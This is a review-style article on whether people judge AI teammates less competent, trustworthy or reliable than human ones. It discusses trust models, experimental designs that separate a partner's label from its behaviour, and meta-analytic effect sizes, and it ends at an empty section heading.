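# Perceived competence of AI and human teammates: expectations, trust, reliance and performance under load

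## The question and its basic terms

A human-AI team is a group of at least one person and one AI system who work interdependently towards a shared goal. Psychologists and engineers study how competent people in such teams think the AI is, whether they trust it, and whether they act on its output. They have long asked the same questions about human colleagues. Comparing AI and human partners raises the narrower question of whether people treat a partner differently merely because they have been told it is an AI.

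Suppose a participant in a laboratory study sees a map of a flooded town on a screen. She has ten minutes to send rescue boats where people need them most. An unseen partner works on the same map. It sends its own boats, sometimes suggests a destination for one of hers, and will run a whole district if she hands it over. Before the task starts, the experimenter tells half of the participants that the partner is another participant and the other half that it is an AI. The partner follows the same script in both groups, and four out of five of its choices are good.

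The flood task is an invention, but real experiments have this build. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), whose participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could give up control of a pump. Some could give it to an automatic controller and others to what they took for another operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump both times. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, put everyone through an identical session on a computer and told some that they were dealing with the computer, others that they were dealing with its programmers. (Elsewhere the deception runs the other way, and a hidden human plays the AI, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz study.)

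The partner label is what the experimenter says about the partner. The label effect is any difference in outcome that the label alone causes while the partner's behaviour stays the same.

Researchers do not agree on what "team" means. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, found no consistent definition or terminology in the literature. Some definitions require only that people and AI systems must coordinate to finish a task. A stricter one requires a machine with a high degree of agency that communicates, conveys its intentions and develops a shared understanding of the task with the person, and it requires the two to depend on each other. The most useful elements of these definitions are interdependence and a common goal. The flood task has both if the two partners receive a single score for the town.

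### Competence, actual and perceived

The partner's actual competence is its record of four good choices in five. Perceived competence is what the participant thinks that record is, or would be. The two can easily differ. If the partner's first two proposals happen to be bad, her estimate may drop to one in two, even though the partner is still scripted to make four good choices in five.

Calibration is the match between perceived and actual competence, and it can change even when nobody's opinion does. If the experimenter switches halfway through to a worse script that is right only three times in five, a participant who doesn't notice will keep a belief that is now wrong.

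A label effect on perceived competence therefore does not show which group has misjudged the partner. Suppose the partner's true success rate is 80%. If people who believe the partner is human estimate 80% and people who believe it is an AI estimate 65%, the AI label has made people underestimate the partner. If the estimates are instead 95% and 80%, the gap is still fifteen points, but the "AI" group is right and the "human" group overestimates the partner.

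### Trust and the three judgements behind it

The standard account of trust at work comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something important to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other. Handing a district to the partner and no longer checking on it fits this definition well, but going along with a partner does not always involve trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with someone they distrust if a manager will punish that person for cheating. They add that a boss who reliably punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable without being trusted.

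In their model, trust rests on three judgements about the other party. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain, so a company may trust a gifted analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish motive, as a mentor does for a protégé. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. The model also includes propensity to trust, a stable trait that matters most before the truster has any information about the other party.

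Perceived competence is a judgement of ability, so it covers only one of Mayer and colleagues' three factors. They hold that the three can vary independently, and that a perceived lack of any of them can undermine trust. Trust can therefore change while perceived competence stays the same. In the flood-map task, a participant may think her partner is excellent at judging where boats should go but still refuse to give it a district, because she suspects it of collecting the easy rescues for itself. She might suspect another participant of this but never an AI, or she might suppose that an AI has no concern for her at all.

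This is also where the model fits machines least well. Mayer and colleagues wrote it for a party that people perceive as acting with a will of its own. Lee and See observe that automation has no intentions, though it embodies those of its designers, and that people may credit it with motives as it becomes more sophisticated. They replace ability with performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably; integrity with process, meaning how it works and whether its methods suit the situation; and benevolence with purpose, meaning the reason someone built it.

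A related distinction is between cognitive trust, the willingness to depend on a partner because one believes it is able and reliable, and affective trust, which develops from felt care or attachment. A label could plausibly change one without changing the other, and an experiment that measures only a single overall "trust" score would not show which had changed.

### From trust to reliance

Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a proposed destination or leaving a district to the partner. Mayer and colleagues separate the willingness to take a risk from actually taking it. In their account, a person compares her trust with the risk she perceives in the situation, and acts only if her trust is greater. If the stakes rise so that one bad choice loses the whole town, a participant may keep every district for herself even though she trusts her partner as much as before.

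Lee and See, writing about automation, make a similar distinction but order the steps differently. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude, whereas the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is closer to an intention. This difference affects what a questionnaire should include. Respondents report an attitude when they rate "I trust this partner" and an intention when they rate "I would let this partner run my district unwatched", and the two answers may not agree.

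In Lee and See's model, workload, the effort of engaging the automation, perceived risk, the person's confidence in her own skill and the time available all affect whether trust leads to reliance. A participant who trusts her partner may run out of time before she can complete the handover. Another who does not trust her partner may accept every proposal in the last minute because she can no longer check them. An observer who judged trust only by the accepted proposals would misjudge both participants.

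Lee and See aim for appropriate reliance rather than more reliance. They use "calibration" for the match between trust and capability, which is one step beyond the match between perceived and actual competence. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, which leads to misuse. They cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Trust that falls short of capability leads to disuse, and here they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

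They also describe a loop between trust and reliance. People learn what automation can do largely by relying on it, so someone who starts out distrustful may never get the evidence that would change her mind. Two participants whose trust differs only slightly before the task starts could end up relying on their partners very differently, with one leaving half the town to her partner and the other doing everything herself.

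### Two starting theories

Whether the label should matter at all depends on which of two theories one begins from.

According to the social-actors view, people treat computers much as they treat each other. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, concluded from a programme of experiments that people's interactions with computers, television and new media are "fundamentally social and natural". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explained that people apply social rules and expectations to computers mindlessly. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, wrote that people behave *as if* computers warranted human treatment while knowing perfectly well that they do not, so the theory does not require anyone to mistake a computer for a person.

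That last work applied the idea to teams. Fifty-six students ranked twelve objects by their value for surviving in a desert, discussed each with a computer, and ranked them again. The computer's ranking was a systematic reordering of the student's own, so every student faced the same amount of disagreement. Students told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer came to see it as a teammate and moved their rankings towards its suggestions. Sharing a team name with the computer had no such effect. The experiment had no human partner, so Nass and colleagues used earlier research on human teams for comparison. Their result shows that a computer can prompt team behaviour, but it does not show whether a person would have prompted more.

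The social-actors view predicts almost no label effect in the flood task. The same moves and messages should earn the same ratings and handovers, whichever label the partner has. This may no longer hold for every machine. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated an original study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers like humans. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for emerging technology, which may or may not still include AI partners.

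The opposing position is a family of theories which hold that people have separate beliefs about machines and apply them once they know what the partner is. In one version, which *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* contrasts with the social-actors view, the partner's humanness is decisive, and people feel fundamentally less connected to a computer. The threshold model of social influence is more selective. As *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* summarises it, people who face equally realistic behaviour show stronger deliberate social responses when they believe the partner is human, while their automatic reactions stay the same. The outcomes at issue here, rating a partner's competence and deciding whether to give it a district, look like deliberate acts, so under this model the label could affect them.

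Other versions concern learning. *An online survey of encouragement strategies for older adults' daily worries* argues that trust in people develops through accumulated social contact, while trust in machines develops more through functional reliability and physical design. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a possible compromise, in which people may first apply habits learned with other people, then replace them with machine-specific habits after enough practice.

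All of these predict that the label affects at least some outcomes, but they don't settle the direction of the effect. A person with separate beliefs about machines may think they are quicker and steadier than people at computing routes, but very bad at guessing which family will refuse to leave its house. Because ability is specific to a domain, the same label could raise perceived competence on one task and lower it on another.

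### The chain of reasoning

A common worry about human-AI teams joins these terms into one argument:

1. The label "AI" lowers perceived competence.
2. Lower perceived competence lowers trust.
3. Lower trust lowers reliance.
4. Lower reliance harms the team's coordination and performance.
5. High workload and stress enlarge the harm.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 requires both the separate-beliefs position and unfavourable beliefs about the machine on the task in hand. Premise 2 can fail if benevolence or integrity makes up for a poor rating of ability. It may also matter more for some behaviours than for others. Drawing on research about human collaboration, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) write in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that perceived competence mainly determines whether people delegate tasks and accept a partner's output, while benevolence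 and integrity determine whether they share information. If so, a label that changed only perceived competence should be more likely to affect delegation than information sharing.

Premise 3 could fail because of any of the factors that Lee and See place between trust and action. Premise 4 depends on how well the participant and her partner each choose. If she would choose well seven times in ten and her partner eight, she loses rescues by keeping a district from the partner. If she would choose well nine times in ten, keeping the district saves lives, even if she does so out of prejudice. Premise 5 could fail because pressure might also have the opposite effect, leaving people too busy to do anything except accept what the partner proposes.

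The size of each link matters as much as whether it exists. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), so it can be compared across studies that used different scales. As a rough guide, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Effects shrink as they pass along a chain. Suppose the AI label lowers perceived competence by a g of 0.5, each standard deviation drop in perceived competence lowers trust by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation drop in trust lowers reliance by 0.4 standard deviations. If the links are linear and the label affects reliance only through this chain, it lowers reliance by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

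## Separating what people believe about a partner from what the partner does

Comparing people who have a human partner with people who have an AI partner doesn't isolate the label effect, because the two partners also do different things. In the flood task, a real AI might send each boat within half a second, word every suggestion the same way and keep misjudging the same kind of street. A real person would hesitate, forget a district and apologise. If the human-AI teams rescue fewer people, we can't tell from the scores whether the word "AI" made their members hold back or the AI was a worse partner.

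AI and human partners behave differently even when designers build the AI to pass as an ordinary colleague. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in three-member chat groups without telling anyone. A statistical model used conversational features such as tone and vocabulary to identify the AI in 95% of groups with two humans and one AI.

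Researchers can reduce the differences between human and AI partners by performance matching, which means using partners that do equally well at the task. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) included only performance-matched studies in their meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. But partners with the same score can still differ in timing, manner and appearance, and a partner that does well on its own can do badly in a team. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, tested a software pilot for a three-member drone crew. With simple programs in the other two seats, it scored 889, against a mean of 767 for human pilots. Cooke and colleagues still predicted that it would do better independently than as a team player, because it would time its messages badly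 and give its teammates poor back-up.

### Four teams instead of two

To separate label from behaviour, an experimenter has to vary them independently. The team scores below are invented.

| | Label "human" | Label "AI" | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner really human | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Partner really an AI | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| Effect of the partner's behaviour | −10 | −6 | |

The label effect is the average of the two differences in the right-hand column, −6 and −2, which is −4. The behaviour effect is the average of the two differences in the bottom row, −10 and −6, which is −8. The naive comparison uses only the correctly labelled human and AI teams and gives 68 − 80 = −12, the sum of the two effects. The same −12 would appear if the difference came entirely from the label or entirely from the partner's behaviour.

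The size of the label effect also depends on who the partner really is, which is called an interaction. The label lowers the score by six points when the partner is human and by two when it is an AI, so the interaction is −2 − (−6) = +4. This may be because the real AI behaves so much like a machine that the label adds little.

Because of the interaction, the average effect of the label, −4, applies to neither partner. An experimenter who changed the label using only human partners would report −6, and one who used only AI partners would report −2. Both results would be correct, but a reader who didn't know which partner each experimenter had used might think they contradicted each other.

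### Imagined scenarios

In the design that is easiest to run, participants have no actual partner. They read a short description of a team whose new member is either a human or an AI, and say how they would respond. Georganta and Ulfert ran an online experiment of this kind with 127 people.

A scenario can show what people expect of an AI colleague, but it can't hold the partner's behaviour constant, because participants imagine that behaviour themselves. One reader may picture the chatbot on her bank's website while another pictures a capable new colleague, and each rates what she pictured. Researchers can specify some of the behaviour, for instance that the partner made good choices in four of its last five attempts, but readers will still imagine the rest. This may affect the ratings considerably. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, people rated AI partners well below human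 ones on qualities such as rapport and empathy when they imagined the interaction (g = −0.71), but not when they actually interacted (g = 0.08).

Participants may also guess the hypothesis and give the answers they think the researcher wants. Guessing is easiest when one person rates a human version and an AI version side by side, since only the label changes. To prevent this, researchers usually show each person one version, as Georganta and Ulfert did. This only partly helps, because someone who has just answered twenty questions about trusting "your new AI teammate" can probably work out what the study is about.

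### A hidden human in the part of the AI

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of a machine. The method dates from the early 1980s, when researchers wanted to test computers that could hold a conversation but had none. To measure the effect of the label, researchers keep the partner human throughout and tell only some participants that it is an AI (top row of the table). In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke told two members of a three-member team either that their pilot was a "synthetic" agent or that the pilot was a human working elsewhere. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes 46 all-human teams; some participants believed that one or more of their teammates were autonomous agents.

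*Vero* (Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to pass off a human as an AI teammate that needs only a video-conferencing program. The human, or confederate, tapes over the camera, changes the account name to "Vero" and appears as an animated shape. Five animations stand for idling, listening, speaking, wanting the next turn and greeting. Participants first watch a video that presents Vero as a state-of-the-art AI and includes a clip of Google's Duplex assistant booking a haircut by telephone. The video also tells them that Vero has several voices and accents, to explain why confederates sound different from one another, and that it is classified, to explain why nobody has heard of it.

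The confederates who play Vero rehearse and speak from a script, with stock lines for questions it doesn't cover, such as "That is not in my database." In a trial, 23 confederates worked with 168 participants in 69 teams. The teams thought up uses for a common object and ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon. Afterwards, 92% of the participants said that Vero was most likely a technology. Their attitudes to robots and to new technology made no significant difference to whether they believed Vero was one.

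That question is a manipulation check, which tests whether participants took in or believed what the experimenter told them. Vero passed, but the participants' reasons reveal another weakness of the method. Almost a quarter of those who took Vero for an AI said it was like something they already knew, and several named Siri, Alexa or Google. Others mentioned its limited knowledge or canned replies. The confederates were convincing partly because they imitated the voice assistants of the time, so participants' reactions may not carry over to an AI that converses freely. A confederate who dropped the script would create the opposite problem, since participants would then meet an "AI" with human common sense and human lapses. Researchers can reduce these problems by basing the script on records of a real system. Where the system exists, it is better to fill the bottom row of the table as well.

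Confederates posing as an AI also react to how participants treat them. Some of Vero's confederates reported that participants ignored them, and others met sarcasm or insults. An insulted confederate may become curt, and then the partner's behaviour changes along with the label. Schecter and colleagues trained their confederates to keep their composure, and checked that those playing the same role spoke at similar length. Where the set-up allows, researchers can also keep confederates from knowing which label participants have heard.

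The comparison also depends on the human teammate's skill. A novice and an expert set very different standards for the AI, and a report that mentions only a "human teammate" doesn't tell the reader which standard was used. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) used a virtual-reality spacecraft task to compare a human newcomer with an expert experimenter posing as an AI, so the label and the skill changed together. Cooke and colleagues guarded against this by comparing their software pilot with two kinds of all-human crew, one with an ordinary pilot and one with a high-functioning pilot.

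### A real AI passed off as human

The studies in the bottom row use the reverse deception, in which the partner is always software but some participants are told it is a person. *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate* reports two such studies, one with a chess puzzle and one with a truss design task. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan used the same design with a pasteurisation plant, where one automatic controller was described in two ways. Software works well as the partner because it can follow the same rule in both groups.

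It is hard to convince participants that an AI partner is human. An AI that answers too fast or writes too smoothly may give itself away, but the experimenter can slow it down or limit what participants see of it. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had three people and one simple program play ten rounds of a game. Each player received 100 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally among the four. Players saw the group's total but never what any one member had given. The experimenters told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The 236 people in the final sample contributed about the same amount in both cases.

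A non-significant difference does not prove that there is no difference, so Mutzner and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a chosen size. The test, which they had not registered in advance, ruled out effects larger than their chosen limit of 5 tokens in either direction, or about 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations, like the one at the end of the invented chain from label to reliance, would still fit within those limits. The label may have mattered little because nobody could see what the fourth player did, which made the label believable but also left little reason to treat that player differently. Mutzner and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

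Even in this simple setting, 44 of the 236 participants (18.6%) said they had at some point doubted the description of their group. Excluding them would mean the two groups were no longer the random halves that the experimenter created, since people who doubt an "AI" may differ in temperament or experience from people who doubt a "human". Mutzner and colleagues kept everyone in the main analysis, then repeated it without the doubters and got the same result.

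The damage that disbelief does can be estimated. Let *a* be the share of the AI-labelled group who believe their partner is an AI, and *b* the share of the human-labelled group who believe the same thing in spite of what they heard. If the label works only through this belief, and the belief has the same effect on everyone, then

observed label effect = (*a* − *b*) × effect of the belief.

Suppose that believing the partner is an AI lowers the team's score by 6 points, that 90% of the first group accept the AI label and that 20% of the second group suspect an AI anyway. The observed effect is then (0.9 − 0.2) × −6, or −4.2. An experimenter who knows both shares can divide by 0.7 to recover the −6. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, if the doubters were spread evenly over the two groups and ignored the label, the limit of 5 tokens would rise to 5 ÷ 0.814, or about 6, so disbelief on that scale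 could not have hidden a large effect.

### Crossing true and stated identity

Only an experiment with all four combinations of stated and actual partner can estimate the label effect, the behaviour effect and their interaction together. The clearest example is *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), in which 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Of the 350 who played against a person, 170 were told the truth and 180 were told they faced a bot. Of the 348 who played against a bot, 188 were told the truth and 160 were told they faced a person. The bot was a learning algorithm that could choose moves but not chat.

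The bot's behaviour and its label had opposite effects on cooperation. Across both labels, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with real bots and 41% with real humans, so the bot's behaviour helped. Disclosing that the bot was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. In an experiment with only the two truthfully labelled conditions, these effects would have offset each other, and neither could have been measured separately. The main regression has no term for the combination of true and stated identity, so it does not test for an interaction like the one in the invented table.

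The effect of the label is harder to isolate when the partner can respond. If people cooperate less with a supposed bot, a real bot that learns will become less cooperative in turn. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues saw something like this: their bot's learned estimate of its payoff fell further when participants knew it was a bot. By the fiftieth round, the difference between the labels therefore includes the partner's reaction to being treated differently. The early rounds are less affected by this reaction. In round 2, the partner has made only one move, before it could react to anything. Among people whose partners had made the same first move, those who thought they faced a bot cooperated less. In round 1, before anyone had seen a move, the label made no significant difference.

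Jenna Korentsides studied true and stated partner identity in a more team-like task for her doctoral thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, *Teamwork and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Participants solved timed puzzles in a bomb-defusal simulation, once with a human partner and once with an AI, and Korentsides misled some of them about which was which. She examined whether the partner's identity affected team performance through trust and communication, and whether AI literacy, meaning familiarity and comfort with AI, altered the effects.

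Teams with a real human partner made fewer mistakes and completed more puzzles in less time. Participants also rated the team's performance higher when the partner was human, whether they believed it was a human or an AI. These differences came from the partner's behaviour, since they appeared whichever label people believed. On such a task, a study that always labelled partners truthfully could wrongly attribute them to the AI label. Korentsides did not match the partners on performance, so her results can't show how people would judge an AI that defused bombs as well as a person.

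Participants with high AI literacy trusted AI partners less and human partners more, while those with low AI literacy did the reverse. In a sample with equal numbers of both, these patterns could cancel out, so that on average people would appear to trust the two kinds of partner equally. In another prisoner's dilemma experiment, reported in *When Trust Collides* (2025), the effect of the partner's declared identity on cooperation also varied between groups, in this case by gender.

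The human partners in this task were better, so the literate participants' distrust was not necessarily prejudice, and their trust may have been better calibrated than that of the less literate participants. Literacy may not have caused the difference, because Korentsides measured it and could not assign it at random. People who know a lot about AI probably also differ from others in age, education and much else. Giving every participant both kinds of partner removes a lot of noise, because each person serves as their own comparison, but anyone who meets a human and then an AI can guess what the experimenter wants to compare. Misleading some participants helps, because those who try to confirm the hypothesis will then sometimes favour the wrong partner.

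### Asking afterwards what people believed

Some researchers don't label the partner as human or AI, and ask participants at the end what they thought it was. Ju and Aral (2025) did this in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, and they treat the answers as a measured belief rather than a manipulated label. This matters because people form the belief during the task, partly from how well the work is going.

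Yan and colleagues found that people did no better than chance at telling AI teammates from human ones. After working in chat groups, 786 people made 1,572 judgements about whether a teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option. They called AI teammates AI 32% of the time and human teammates AI 28% of the time. Their judgements were almost unrelated to the conversational features that the statistical model used to identify the AI, but were modestly related to how human and how trustworthy the teammate had seemed.

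If people who say their partner was an AI also report less trust, the belief may have lowered their trust, or they may have taken the partner for a machine because they already distrusted it. The same problem arises when labels fail a manipulation check and the experimenter regroups participants by what they say they believed. The manipulation check can also be affected, because participants who are asked late answer partly from their impressions of the task. Asking earlier can raise a suspicion that they might never have had.

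An experiment without labels can measure the effect of behaviour well. Yan and colleagues did not tell participants that any teammate was an AI, yet participants trusted the AI teammates slightly less than the human ones (5.22 against 5.47 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had instructed about half of the AI teammates to be supportive and the rest to be contrarian. Trust averaged 5.57 for the supportive agents, a little above the humans, and 4.87 for the contrarian ones.

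## Whether an AI partner is judged less competent

On average, people rate AI partners as less competent than human partners who do equally well at the task. Two decades of experiments support this part of premise 1. The evidence that the word "AI" itself lowers the rating is weaker, and nearly all the experiments used machines far less capable than current ones.

### What a competence rating measures

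Zhou and colleagues, whose meta-analysis supplies most of the evidence here, define perceived competence as an evaluation of the partner's intelligence and domain knowledge, or of how effectively and efficiently it performs the task. The same person can rate a partner differently on these two measures. For example, a participant in the flood task could think her partner very clever but too slow to send boats.

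Psychologists usually pair competence with warmth. *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definitions, in which competence covers perceived ability (intelligence, skill, creativity) and warmth perceived intent (friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity). According to McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), people form these impressions of a new agent quickly and automatically, then use them to decide whether to continue the interaction. Likeability, as Zhou and colleagues define it, is close to warmth.

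Agency is the capacity to start actions intentionally and cause one's own decisions. A partner can seem competent without it. For example, a participant may believe that the AI picks the right street every time, but only because an engineer wrote good rules. The label alone can change how much agency people see. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which everyone talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting, but this does not show whether they also thought he was better at his job.

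Most researchers measure competence with a short list of adjectives. In Harris-Watson and colleagues' first study, people rated how competent, confident, capable, efficient, intelligent and skilful an AI seemed, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The warmth list was friendly, well-intentioned, trustworthy, warm, good-natured and sincere. Because "confident" counts towards competence, an AI could score higher by stating wrong answers firmly. Counting "trustworthy" towards warmth makes it harder to separate an impression of the partner from trust in it. Among the 536 people in that study, the competence and warmth scores correlated at 0.46, so they shared about a fifth of their variance. Something that makes a machine less likeable may therefore also lower its competence rating.

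Ratings on adjectives like these measure little about teamwork. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires with parallel wordings for AI and human partners. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements that begin "I had the feeling that", such as "the agent was dependable" and "the agent was able to incorporate information I shared". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the pair as a unit, such as "The agent and I supported each other". Cooperativity scores correlated with ratings of competence at 0.74 on average and with warmth at 0.57. People therefore tend to find a competent partner cooperative, but they can also rate a partner as competent and uncooperative.

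The timing of the questions matters too. In the *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), each participant thought up creative uses for objects with a human partner and with OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants answered questions about their partners only after the last of three sessions, so that the questions could not change how they chatted. But this meant that they rated one of the partners from memory, with another session in between.

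None of these instruments measures actual skill. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players cannot see their own cards and depend on a limited supply of hints from each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that people who played it with an AI thought the AI was giving bad hints and making bad plays. The laboratory compares this with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that commentators first took for a mistake and later called genius. Siu and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* that objective performance may only weakly predict which AI teammates people prefer.

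### The pooled evidence

Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, screened 11,456 records and kept 162 studies that compared responses to an AI partner and a human partner. The pooled analyses used 146 of these studies, published between 2003 and 2024. Each study had to match the AI and human partners on performance, task and role, but their voice and appearance could differ. The AI could be a working program, a hidden person playing the AI, or a character in a written scenario.

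Twenty-three of the studies measured perceived competence, with a pooled effect of g = −0.457 (95% CI −0.61 to −0.30). If ratings of both kinds of partner follow bell curves of equal width, the average rating of an AI falls at about the 32nd percentile of the ratings of humans, and a randomly chosen rating of a human is higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 63% of the time. On Harris-Watson and colleagues' five-point scale, where individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.83, the gap would be about 0.4 of a point.

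Zhou and colleagues pooled 22 other responses in the same way. A minus sign means that the response was lower with an AI partner.

| Response | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency attributed to the partner | −0.705 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Prosocial behaviour towards the partner | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Responsibility attributed to the partner | −0.511 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
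| Perceived competence | −0.457 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement | −0.376 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Naturalness of the interaction | −0.368 | −1.24 to 0.50 | 5 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.352 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Perceived social presence | −0.284 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Pleasantness of feelings | −0.226 | −0.57 to 0.12 | 10 |
| Enjoyment of the interaction | −0.182 | −0.69 to 0.32 | 7 |
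| Relational qualities (rapport, empathy) | −0.157 | −0.40 to 0.09 | 17 |
| Subjective workload | −0.157 | −0.54 to 0.23 | 5 |
| Subjective trust | −0.109 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Emotional arousal | −0.087 | −0.34 to 0.17 | 6 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.086 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Engagement in the task | −0.063 | −0.31 to 0.19 | 10 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
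| Social alignment (advice taking, synchrony) | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Objective task performance | 0.008 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |
| Sense of one's own control | 0.010 | −0.14 to 0.16 | 9 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.025 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.085 | −0.12 to 0.29 | 19 |
| Wish to interact again | 0.105 | −0.10 to 0.31 | 6 |

The clear gaps are all in the upper part of the table, in what people think the partner is and how kindly or morally they treat it. Effects on trust and on people's own performance are close to zero, which suggests that the later premises of the chain may not hold.

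There is strong evidence that the competence gap exists. By Zhou and colleagues' Bayesian estimate, the data are about 10,000 times more probable if there is a gap than if there is none. The size of the gap varies between experiments, and chance differences between samples can't explain about 78% of the variation in results. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.3, so the true effect in a new experiment of the same general kind could be anywhere from about −1.1 to +0.2. In some settings, people probably rate the AI as equally or slightly more competent.

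Because the partners performed equally well, the gap also means that people underrated the AI, overrated the human or did both.

### Whether the label or the looks cause the gap

Many of the studies in the meta-analysis changed more than the partner's label. A participant might meet a plastic robot in one condition and a human research assistant in the other, both following the same script. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the competence results by features of the partner and the setting.

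| Type of study | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Average AI rating as a percentile of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners looked different | −0.614 | −0.76 to −0.47 | 15 | 27th |
| Partners looked the same | −0.170 | −0.43 to 0.09 | 8 | 43rd |
| Physical AI (a robot) | −0.669 | −0.82 to −0.52 | 13 | 25th |
| Virtual AI | −0.233 | −0.44 to −0.02 | 10 | 41st |
| Face to face | −0.712 | −0.86 to −0.57 | 9 | 24th |
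| Through a computer | −0.275 | −0.48 to −0.07 | 13 | 39th |

When the partners looked the same, the gap was less than a third as large as when they looked different, and it was no longer statistically significant. These eight studies come closest to isolating the effect of the label, but they don't establish that the label has no effect or that the whole gap is a reaction to robots' bodies and faces.

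The confidence interval doesn't support that conclusion. It runs from slightly in the AI's favour to −0.43, which is nearly as large as the overall average. With eight studies this noisy, a significance test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of roughly 0.35, and would usually miss a small but real effect of −0.2. The interval is also too wide to pass an equivalence test like the one Mutzner and colleagues ran.

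Matching the partners' looks may also reduce the measured effect of the label. Researchers often give an AI partner a different face or voice to make its stated identity believable, and without that difference more participants may disbelieve the label. At the rates of disbelief in the previous section's invented example, an observed effect of −0.170 would correspond to an effect of about −0.24 for the belief itself.

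The rows of the table also overlap. A robot in the room is physical, meets people face to face and looks nothing like a human partner, whereas a text-only partner is usually none of these things. Zhou and colleagues had too few studies to test the features together, so they could not tell which one accounts for the gap. For an unseen partner like the one in the flood task, the virtual and computer-mediated rows are the best guide. Both show a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and both intervals exclude zero, though the one for virtual AI does so narrowly.

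In *Human-AI collaboration in a cooperative game setting* (Ashktorab et al., 2020), 164 people played an online word-association game in which each side could see only part of the information. Players who believed their partner was human rated it as more intelligent and more creative than those who believed it was an AI. They also liked it more, felt more rapport with it and described it in more positive words. The partner's appearance can hardly explain these differences. Worse play by the supposed AI is also an unlikely explanation, since the two groups won equally often and took the same number of turns.

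This is good evidence that the belief can lower ratings of intelligence. It is less clear that the belief lowers perceived competence in particular, because every rating fell at once, as it would if players simply felt less warmth towards machines in general. Players in 2020 also had some reason to doubt a computer's ability at word association, and the same label might have had a different effect in an arithmetic game. *Effects of communication directionality and AI agent differences in human-AI interaction*, a follow-up with 199 players, found that both game outcomes and players' impressions differed significantly from one AI agent to another.

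### Differences between one AI and another

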